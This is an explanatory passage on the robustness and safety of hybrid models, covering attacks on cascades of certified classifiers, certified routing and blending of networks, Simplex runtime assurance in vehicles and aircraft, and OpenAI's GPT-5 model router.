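The opaque part has a lower average error than the simple part, but its worst error is much larger. If no check can predict whether a new region will resemble the South, using the simple part for all new regions slightly raises the average error and lowers the worst one from 1.4 to 0.9. With a linear model that had an error of 3 in one region, the opaque part would be the better choice.

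If the simple model is a decision tree and the opaque model is a forest, their maximum deviation, the largest difference between their predicted probabilities, can show whether the choice between them matters. If it is at most 0.05 across the unfamiliar inputs, it makes little difference which model is used. Where the models differ a lot and no one can tell which is right, Wei and colleagues suggest being cautious about both and perhaps making no prediction.

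The case for a simple fallback is strongest when the model's form is based on a physical law, or when every answer it can give is tolerable. A decision tree that chooses between doses of 5 and 10 milligrams can't recommend 500, although it may still choose the wrong one. Control engineers prove that a backup controller keeps a machine within safe limits. Courts and lenders have no equivalent guarantee, because either possible answer can do serious harm if it is wrong. For an unfamiliar defendant or borrower, there is no general reason, on current evidence, to trust a rule list over a random forest, and referring the case to a person may be the better fallback.

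## Attacks on cascades

Routing can fail by accident when the first model is confident but wrong, and an attacker can also cause it to fail deliberately. Research on such attacks studies systems that combine neural networks with robustness certificates, and none of the models are interpretable. The research is still relevant to hybrid models because their routing has the same structure, and a small change to an input can change which model answers. The main measures are robust accuracy and certified accuracy, which is the share of inputs that a system answers correctly and with a certificate.

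### Why the certificate does not carry over

A cascade of certified models runs its models in a fixed order until one certifies its answer, meaning it proves that the answer stays the same for every change to the input up to a stated size. The cascade then returns that answer with the certificate. If no model can certify its answer, the cascade returns the last model's answer without a certificate.

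*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a certificate can be false for the cascade as a whole even when the model that issued it has proved its own answer stable. The certificate covers only that model, and a nearby input may go to a different one.

Suppose the input is a single number, and the certificates should protect against changes of up to 1. The first model outputs A below 5 and B above 5, so it can certify A for inputs below 4. The second model outputs A below 2 and B above 2, so it can certify B for inputs above 3.

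| Input | First model | Second model | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | A, certified | B, certified | A, certified |
| 4.1 | A, not certified | B, certified | B, certified |

At 3.9, the first model certifies A, and the cascade returns A. At 4.1, the first model still answers A, as the certificate at 3.9 guarantees, but it can't certify that answer because 4.1 is less than 1 away from 5. The cascade therefore passes the input to the second model, which certifies B. A change of 0.2 has reversed the cascade's answer, although the certificate was supposed to cover changes of up to 1. The proof by Mangal and colleagues uses the opposite direction, from 4.1 to 3.9, where the first model becomes able to certify its answer and the cascade returns that answer instead of the second model's.

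Both models' certificates still hold, because a certificate proves that an answer is stable, not that it is right. Two models can therefore certify opposite answers to the same input. The cascade also changes its answer at 4, although neither model changes its own answer there.

The same reasoning gives a test for a cascade of two models. If both models give the same answer and the second can certify it, the cascade's answer is safe. At any nearby input, the second model still gives that answer. The first could override it only by certifying a different one, but that certificate would also cover the original input, where both models gave the same answer. A certificate from the first model alone isn't enough to show that the cascade's answer is safe.

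### How often the attack works

Mangal and colleagues turned their proof into an attack. For a given image, they take each network in the cascade that disagrees with the cascade's answer and search for a small change to the image that leaves every earlier network without a certificate but gives the chosen network one. They always try the last network as well, because the cascade will use its answer even without a certificate. The attacker must be able to calculate how each network's outputs respond to changes in the image.

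Tests of the attack used 15 cascades that Wong and colleagues built in 2018, each with two to seven networks of the same design. The images were handwritten digits from MNIST and photographs from CIFAR-10. The table gives six of the results.

| Images and allowed change | Best single network, certified accuracy | Cascade, claimed certified accuracy | Share of those claims the attack disproved | Cascade, accuracy under attack |
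|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1 | 95.5% | 96.3% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| Digits, each pixel by up to 0.3 | 56.2% | 65.4% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Digits, overall distance of up to 1.58 | 44.0% | 74.5% | 52.0% | 35.8% |
| Photographs, each colour value by up to 2 steps of 255 | 52.7% | 64.9% | 10.5% | 58.2% |
| Photographs, each colour value by up to 8 steps of 255 | 20.6% | 28.3% | 16.0% | 23.8% |
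| Photographs, overall distance of up to 36/255 | 51.7% | 58.7% | 3.4% | 56.7% |

In the first row, the cascade's answers were correct and supposedly certified for 96.3% of the digits (the paper's abstract gives 97%). The attack succeeded on over 88% of those, reducing the cascade's accuracy to 11.2%. The best single network in that cascade gives a correct answer with a valid certificate for 95.5% of the digits, so adding the other networks greatly reduced worst-case accuracy.

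In Mangal and colleagues' tests, accuracy under attack was lower than the best single network's certified accuracy for seven of the 15 cascades, although they say this is almost always the case. All seven were digit cascades, and for one the difference was less than a tenth of a percentage point. The digit cascades may have done worse because they contained more networks, which gives more chances for one to disagree with the others.

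However, the results on photographs don't show that those cascades were safer than a single network. A single network's certified accuracy is a guaranteed minimum, whereas accuracy under attack is only a maximum, because a better attack might break more answers. On the digits in the second row, a slower version of the attack that used the actual certification procedure lowered accuracy from 7.7% to 4.9%. That cascade was also less accurate on unaltered digits, at 65.8% against 85.2% for the best single network.

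### A vote with a valid certificate

As a repair, Mangal and colleagues propose a weighted vote. Every network votes for an answer, and the answer with the most votes wins. The system certifies the winner only if

certified votes for the winner > all uncertified votes + certified votes for any one other answer.

The count assumes the worst case, in which every network without a certificate switches to the runner-up. If two of three equally weighted networks certify "7" and the third answers "1" without a certificate, the count is 2 against 1, and "7" is safe. If only one network certifies "7", the vote can't certify it.

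A majority vote among networks can certify more inputs than any one of them can alone. Mangal and colleagues give a hypothetical example of three networks that are each correct and certified on 50 of 100 images, with exactly two succeeding on each of the first 75. The vote has a certified accuracy of 75%. Such gains were hard to get in their first experiments on real images, because the networks must succeed on different images but still overlap enough to form majorities.

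In a hybrid of only two models, the voting repair can't raise certified accuracy above that of the better model. With equal weights, the vote certifies an answer only when both models certify it. With unequal weights, the vote always follows the model with the larger weight, so it certifies exactly what that model certifies alone.

### Certifying the routing decision

*Certify or Predict* (Müller, Balunovic and Vechev, 2021) described a design that avoids the problem a year before the attack appeared. It combines a large, accurate core network, which provides no certificates, with a smaller network that can certify its answers. A selector chooses between them for each input, so the design fits the formal definition of a hybrid model, with the selector defining the region.

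The system issues a certificate only if it can prove two things for every allowed change to the input:

1. The selector still picks the certified network.
2. The certified network still gives the same answer.

Together these ensure that no allowed change can send the input to the core network. In the earlier numerical example, the cascade would have to prove that the first model keeps its own certificate after any change of up to 1. That is true only for inputs below 3, so the system would issue no certificate at 3.9.

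Inputs that go to the core network get no certificate. The notes to *ACE*, the eth-sri research group's code for this design, recommend against trying to certify the core network, because it is usually too large and it isn't trained for certification.

The selector can be a separate network or a threshold on the entropy of the certified network's probabilities, which is low when the network strongly favours one answer. On CIFAR-10, Müller and colleagues reached 90.1% accuracy on unaltered photographs and 27.5% certified accuracy against changes of up to 2/255 to each colour value. Earlier methods with similar certified accuracy were much less accurate on unaltered photographs.

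Exact proofs are too slow for large networks, so Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, adapted the design to randomized smoothing. This method classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p and every other answer at most q, it stays the same for every change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

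where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius R is 0.64. The selector gets a radius in the same way, and the system's certificate extends only to the smaller of the two. If the selector's radius is 0.4, the whole system's answer is safe only up to 0.4. These certificates rest on sampling, so they hold with a chosen level of statistical confidence rather than with certainty.

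Horváth and colleagues tested several entropy thresholds on ImageNet. A higher threshold sends more images to the certified network.

| Threshold | Images sent to the certified network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 83.4% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 45.0% | 80.0% | 28.2% |
| 0.2 | 63.8% | 75.4% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 78.0% | 68.8% | 39.2% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 57.2% | 42.2% |

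At a threshold of 0.3, the combined system is 11.6 points more accurate on unaltered images than the certified network alone, and its certified accuracy is only 3 points lower. At 0.1, it gains 22.8 points on unaltered images and loses 14 points of certified accuracy. The selector works well because images that the certified network classifies with high confidence tend to be ones it can certify correctly.

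No routing threshold can give the system higher certified accuracy than using the certified network for every input, because the system can certify an input only if that network does. The design is still useful because it improves average accuracy while lowering guaranteed worst-case accuracy only modestly.

Horváth and colleagues also summarise their results by average certified radius. Certified accuracy at a fixed radius is probably the better guide, since Müller later co-wrote *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2025).

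### Blending an accurate and a robust network

Instead of choosing one network, a system can average the probabilities of both. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, combine a standard network, which is accurate but easy to attack, with a robust one:

blended probability = (1 − α) × standard probability + α × robust probability.

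The blend provably keeps the robust network's answer under every allowed change if α is at least ½ and the robust network's top answer always leads the others by at least (1 − α)/α.

With α = 0.8, the required lead is 0.25. Suppose an attack reduces the robust network's probability for the right answer to 0.60 and raises a wrong one to 0.30. Even if the standard network gives the wrong answer a probability of 1, the right answer wins by 0.48 to 0.44. With α = 0.6, the required lead is 0.67, and the wrong answer would win by 0.58 to 0.36. The proof needs no assumption about the standard network, because its weight limits how much it can change the result. That limit doesn't apply when a router lets the standard network decide alone.

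Averaging also helps on unaltered images because the robust network tends to have low confidence when it is wrong. The table shows the average margin between the top two answers for two networks on CIFAR-10.

| Situation | Standard network's lead | Robust network's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, unaltered photograph | 0.982 | 0.854 |
| Wrong answer, unaltered photograph | 0.698 | 0.434 |
| Right answer, photograph under attack | It got none right | 0.774 |
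| Wrong answer, photograph under attack | 0.986 | 0.553 |

Suppose α = 0.6 and the two networks disagree about the same two answers. On an unaltered photograph that only the standard network gets right, its weighted lead is 0.4 × 0.982 = 0.39, which exceeds the robust network's 0.6 × 0.434 = 0.26, so the blend is right. Under attack, the standard network's wrong answer has a weighted lead of 0.39, but the robust network's right answer has 0.46, so the blend is right again. These leads are averages, so individual photographs can turn out differently.

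Bai and colleagues then let a third network choose α for each image. They prove that some α makes the blend right whenever either network is right, but the proof doesn't show how to find it, and always finding it would require the perfect router. An attacker can also target the third network to make it give the standard network more weight. Earlier researchers had broken a similar detector of altered images by attacking the detector and the classifier together, so Bai and colleagues trained the third network on attacks that included attempts to fool it.

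On CIFAR-100, their best system was 85.21% accurate on unaltered photographs and 38.72% accurate under a standard set of four attacks. When they submitted the paper, it ranked second for robustness on a public leaderboard and was about ten points more accurate on unaltered photographs than any other system there. In a smaller experiment on the same dataset, the blend correctly classified 1,173 more unaltered photographs than its robust part alone, but 404 fewer under attack.

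Bai and colleagues show that the system resists the kinds of attack it was trained on, but not how well it would resist new kinds. However, they cite a later benchmark in which their blended classifier did very well against attacks outside its training. A designer who wants a certificate can set a minimum for α, which limits how much weight the third network can give the standard network.

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is a newer version that needs no further training. It makes the standard network's prediction all-or-nothing, so that the prediction no longer carries more weight when an attack has fooled the network. It also widens the difference in confidence between the robust network's sure and unsure answers, using a formula with only three adjustable numbers. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy on unaltered photographs by 7.86 percentage points compared with a leading robust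 network, and lowered accuracy under attack by 0.87 points.

As with certified routing, the combination has slightly lower worst-case accuracy than its robust part but keeps much of the standard part's average accuracy. If a hybrid blended its parts in this way, its decisions would no longer be readable.

### What this means for a rule list

In a hybrid of a rule list and a forest, the answer can change at a rule's threshold even if every rule is sensible and the forest is stable, so the routing boundary needs to be checked separately.

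The three COMPAS rules show how such a check could work. Suppose a person's recorded age and number of prior crimes could each be wrong by one.

| Recorded age and prior crimes | Part that answers | Parts that could answer after a change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35, two | Third rule | Third rule | Always "no reoffence" |
| 35, one | Third rule | First or third rule | Always "no reoffence" |
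| 27, seven | Second rule | Second rule | Always "reoffence" |
| 30, none | First rule | First rule, third rule or forest | Depends on the forest |
| 35, three | Third rule | Third rule or forest | Depends on the forest |
| 27, four | Forest | Forest | Depends on the forest |

The second row shows that moving a record from one rule to another is harmless if both rules give the same answer. In this list, changing a record by one year and one crime never moves it directly from a "reoffence" rule to a "no reoffence" rule, so every reversal involves the forest. The answer for a 30-year-old with no prior crimes is safe only if the forest also predicts no reoffence for every 29-year-old record that the change could produce.

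With two whole-number features, a computer can run the complete hybrid on every record it needs to try, since there are at most nine. Twenty such features would give about 3.5 billion records, so a larger model would need a proof instead. *Derandomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) describes a related method for collections of one-question trees. It calculates certificates without random sampling and handles numerical and categorical features together, as tables of personal records require. However, it applies to smoothed models, so it wouldn't certify an ordinary rule list as it stands.

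Near a threshold, no method can certify which part of the hybrid will answer, because an allowed change to the record can switch it. Horváth and colleagues handle uncertain routing by returning an answer only if both networks agree, and otherwise abstaining. A hybrid could do the same for people close to a threshold, but agreement on the recorded values alone would not certify the answer, because the forest's answer would also have to stay the same across the nearby records it might receive.

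An attacker may not need to cause a wrong answer to do harm. A system that abstains when a certificate fails needs a fallback, which can cost more, require a human operator or give no prediction at all. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes how an attacker can exploit this by making certificates fail, which forces the system onto its fallback. If a hybrid refers every borderline case to a person, an attacker who could push many cases towards the thresholds might overwhelm the reviewers without changing any predictions. Attackers can also manipulate routers between language models.

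## Systems in use

The Simplex architecture, from control engineering, comes closest to the hope of building a safe system from less safe parts. A complex controller runs a machine by default while a simple, verified controller stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could no longer keep it safe. The worst case here is that the machine crashes or otherwise enters an unsafe physical state.

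In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha (2001) questioned the belief that diversity makes software robust, which Knight and Leveson had tested with their 27 missile programs. He proposed giving a simple controller and a complex one different duties. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation committee Sha chaired, describes the aim as keeping the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the complex one. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the simple controller only needs to keep the system safe or make it safe again.

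Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program works but can't prove the same for a fast one. They can still use the fast one safely:

1. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or alter any.
2. If the program finishes before a deadline, a checker goes through the list once to confirm that it is in order.
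3. If the program misses the deadline or fails the check, the slow program sorts the list.

The output is always right, whatever the fast program does. This works because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting one. A controller's commands are harder to check, since it may be impossible to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha instead checks the state the command would lead to. If the simple controller could still recover from that state, the command goes ahead, even if it wasn't the best one.

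### A braking example

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, describe a small simulated rover that can serve as an example. Suppose it drives straight towards a wall. Its top speed is 0.8 metres per second, and its simple controller brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared. From a speed of v, the rover stops after

braking distance = v²/(2 × 1.6).

That is 0.2 metres at top speed and 0.05 metres at half speed. The rover must stop at least 0.2 metres from the wall, and Phan and colleagues add 0.01 metres for obstacles that stick out between its sensors. The simple controller can therefore recover if

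distance to the wall ≥ 0.21 + v²/3.2.

At top speed, the rover needs 0.41 metres. The recoverable set contains every combination of distance and speed that satisfies this condition.

Every 0.1 seconds, the complex controller proposes a command, and the monitor calculates where that command would put the rover 0.1 seconds later. If the new state lies outside the recoverable set, the monitor rejects the command and the simple controller brakes.

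| Distance and speed now | Proposed command | Distance and speed 0.1 s later | Distance needed then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m, 0.8 m/s | Keep going | 0.42 m, 0.8 m/s | 0.41 m | Command goes ahead |
| 0.42 m, 0.8 m/s | Keep going | 0.34 m, 0.8 m/s | 0.41 m | Simple controller brakes |
| 0.42 m, 0.8 m/s | Brake at half strength | 0.34 m, 0.72 m/s | 0.37 m | Simple controller brakes |
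| 0.42 m, 0.4 m/s | Keep going | 0.38 m, 0.4 m/s | 0.26 m | Command goes ahead |

In the second and third rows, the rover stops 0.22 metres from the wall. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so that controller could be a neural network with unknown flaws.

A rover that only brakes never hits the wall, so the combined system is no safer than the brakes alone, but it does let the rover move. Simplex keeps the worst-case safety of the simple part and adds much of the complex part's performance. Certified routing between image classifiers works similarly, though it usually loses a little worst-case accuracy.

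### Neural networks as the complex controller

In the full simulation by Phan and colleagues, a neural network steers the rover past 12 obstacles to a target. After braking, the simple controller turns the rover to a clear heading and drives on. The network takes over again once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. In the original Simplex design, the complex controller stayed off until someone switched it back on.

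The simple controller took over in 456 of 10,000 runs. While it was in charge, the system retrained the network, heavily penalizing every command that would have led out of the recoverable set. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the monitor from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, the network gave an unrecoverable command in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, it did so in 8 and reached the target in 970. Retraining therefore improved the network's worst case as well as its performance, but the eight remaining failures are a good reason to keep the monitor.

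In a pendulum-balancing task, some networks trained with a safeguard that replaced each unrecoverable command with the simple controller's command, and they learned only from the replacements. These networks gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for their own bad commands gave none. If a fallback corrects every mistake during training, the complex model may never learn to avoid those mistakes.

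Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, in which a network sets insulin doses for a diabetic patient. No controller can undo an excessive dose, so the simple controller turns the pump off. A state is recoverable if the patient's blood glucose would stay at or above 4 millimoles per litre with the pump off. This guarantee covers dangerously low blood glucose but not high blood glucose, which turning off the pump can make worse.

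*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback. The rover, for example, could accept a command only after finding and checking a complete stopping plan from the state that the command leads to. Otherwise, it would follow the last plan that passed. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though they sometimes gave unsafe commands. The checks make the whole system safe even though its parts are unverified.

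### Aircraft and spacecraft

Sha sees the same principle in the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws developed for the 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the secondary one can keep it stable. Sha calls the older control laws simple because engineers had used them for more than 25 years and understood them well. By his measure, even a long program has no remaining complexity once engineers have formally verified it. This kind of simplicity differs from interpretability, because a person may be able to read a rule list that nobody has verified.

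The complex part can also be a human. Military jets use automatic ground-collision avoidance to protect pilots who become disoriented or lose consciousness in hard manoeuvres. The system follows the aircraft's path over the terrain, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that crashes into the ground are the leading cause of F-16 fatalities.

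Ground-collision avoidance is also a worked example in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard covers runtime assurance, the general name for systems that supervise a complex function while it operates. Another example is a machine-learning autopilot. The standard divides the protection into an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. These components must meet the assurance level set by a safety assessment, but the complex function doesn't have to, and manufacturers can upgrade it after certification with fewer changes to the approval. ASTM wrote the standard mainly for unmanned aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, whose employers include the Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing, have explained the reasoning behind its revision.

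Recent trials have moved from simulation to real vehicles. Singletary and colleagues tested a runtime-assurance system on a modified F-16 in September 2024 and published the results in March 2026. The aircraft can fly under AI control, but in these tests a human pilot flew it and tried to exceed the limits the system enforces. The backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude.

Their system blends the pilot's commands with the backup's and gives the backup more weight as the aircraft approaches a limit. When the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then dive below 18,700, the aircraft stayed within both limits, and the pilot always kept partial control. When the pilot tried to roll towards a forbidden area, the backup took almost complete control. Bai and colleagues blended image classifiers in a similar way, but they needed a third neural network to estimate the right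 weights. The aircraft system can calculate its weights from the predicted flight path.

Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, although the forces on the aircraft briefly exceeded their limits by fractions of a g. The system's commands stayed within the limits, but the aircraft's controls did not respond exactly as the model predicted.

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a neural network on a small satellite in orbit. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a chosen direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. When the Sun came close to the chosen direction, the network turned the sensor away and kept the required angle from the Sun, but missed the pointing target from about 1,250 seconds into the test.

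A separate statistical model, applied to the flight data, used the network's internal activity to estimate whether the network would meet both requirements. The estimate began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the network missed the target. This warning is useful, but it comes from a single scenario that resembled the data used to build the warning model. Hobbs and colleagues have left the results for the system that enforces safety limits to a later paper, so the published trial does not show how well a fallback would work in orbit.

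### What the guarantee needs

The monitor relies on a correct model of the machine. If dust on the ground reduced the rover's deceleration from 1.6 to 0.7 metres per second squared, stopping from top speed would take 0.46 metres. A rover that started to brake 0.42 metres from the wall would hit it, even though the monitor and the brakes both worked as designed. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system behaves and make the original Simplex design unsuitable. Engineers can test a model against reality, as Hobbs and colleagues did when they compared their simulations with the satellite's flight. The simulated and actual orientations typically differed by less than 5 degrees, with the largest differences just after big turns.

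Someone must prove that the simple fallback controller keeps the machine safe from every state in the recoverable set, or the system must check each recovery plan before relying on it. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller. For example, a neural network must not be able to overwrite the memory of the braking program.

**The monitor must switch controllers in time.** In the second row of the braking example, switching 0.1 seconds late would leave the rover 0.14 metres from the wall, inside its safety margin. Switching 0.3 seconds late would make it hit the wall at about 0.25 metres per second. The monitor also needs accurate measurements. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers know the full state of the machine, which real sensors may not provide.

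Engineers want error rates as low as one in a billion, and they rely on proofs because testing can't easily establish rates that low. Showing such a rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion independent trials without an error, or 95 years at one trial per second. If the 14 test points on the F-16 were a random sample of flights, they would rule out only failure rates above about 19%.

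In Frueh's article on the National Academies report, George Pappas says that safety engineers also restrict where a system may operate until they can show it is safe there, while machine-learning researchers try to build models that work in every environment. A recoverable set is a restriction of this kind. It gives up some performance near the boundary for a guarantee that covers every permitted state, including rare ones that hardly affect an average.

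### Why classifiers usually lack this protection

Nobody has an equivalent of the braking formula for whether a person will reoffend over the next two years, so a monitor can't calculate whether accepting a classifier's prediction would be safe. It also can't check the prediction the way Sha's system checks a sorted list, because checking whether someone will reoffend is as hard as predicting it. The outcome is known up to two years later, too late for the monitor to switch models. Confidence thresholds and learned routers use an estimate instead, which can be wrong for the very inputs that need protection.

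The rule list isn't a verified fallback. In the experiments of Frost and colleagues, a list that covered almost everyone in the COMPAS data was wrong about a third of them. Simple predictors aren't reliably safer on unfamiliar inputs either. A classifier also has no safe state equivalent to a rover stopping. If a court detains someone because of a wrong prediction, correcting it later can't give back the lost time.

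A classifier can have a safe fallback if the larger system around it provides one. The National Academies report suggests that when a self-driving car's vision component is very uncertain, the car should slow down and take more pictures. The component may still fail to identify what is in the road, but the car has more time and distance to stop. This would not protect against a confident mistake, such as taking a pedestrian for a shadow, unless another sensor detected the pedestrian.

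The same approach can limit the harm from decisions that nobody can verify. Sha's example is a pump that gives surgical patients more morphine when they press a button. The manufacturer can't verify a patient's judgement, but the pump can cap the total dose. The cap doesn't show whether a particular request is right, and a low cap could leave someone in pain. Designers of hybrid classifiers could limit what a prediction can trigger, for instance by letting it schedule a review but not refuse a loan. That would reduce the harm from the worst errors without improving worst-case accuracy.

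### GPT-5's router

Commercial chatbots have used routing on a much larger scale, for different reasons. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each message. Both models are opaque, so GPT-5 isn't a hybrid model like those that combine rule lists with forests, and knowing which model the router chose wouldn't explain the answer.

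OpenAI said the router considered the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as asking the model to think hard. It said it kept training the router on signals such as which answers users preferred, when they switched models, and measured correctness. These signals mostly reflect typical use, so they do not guarantee that the router will correctly handle a rare question on which the fast model is confidently wrong.

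The day after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the router had been out of action for part of the previous day and that this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists the malfunction among several problems with the launch. A router failure like this can make answers worse even if neither model changes. The user backlash had other causes too. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that many people missed older models they had come to rely on.

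In September 2025, OpenAI said it would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. This resembles Simplex more than the original router does, because a sign of danger triggers a switch to a model that OpenAI expects to respond better. But the trigger depends on detecting distress in text, so it might miss someone in distress who writes calmly, and nobody has proved that the reasoning model will respond safely.

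OpenAI withdrew the router from most users within months. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes a company update of 11 December 2025 that ended "automatic model switching for reasoning" for free users and subscribers to Go, the cheapest paid plan. Their messages then went by default to GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. *OpenAI rolls back model router for free ChatGPT users* (2025), summarising WIRED's reporting, says the router had reduced the number of daily users, who preferred quick answers to better ones. It also says OpenAI had improved the default model's safety performance.

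Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router in December 2025, but it is unclear whether they still had it in late 2026. dev.ua's *OpenAI is removing the automatic model selection system in ChatGPT* notes that Free and Go users could still select a reasoning model by hand. These users had to decide when to switch, and they may not have known when the fast model was wrong.
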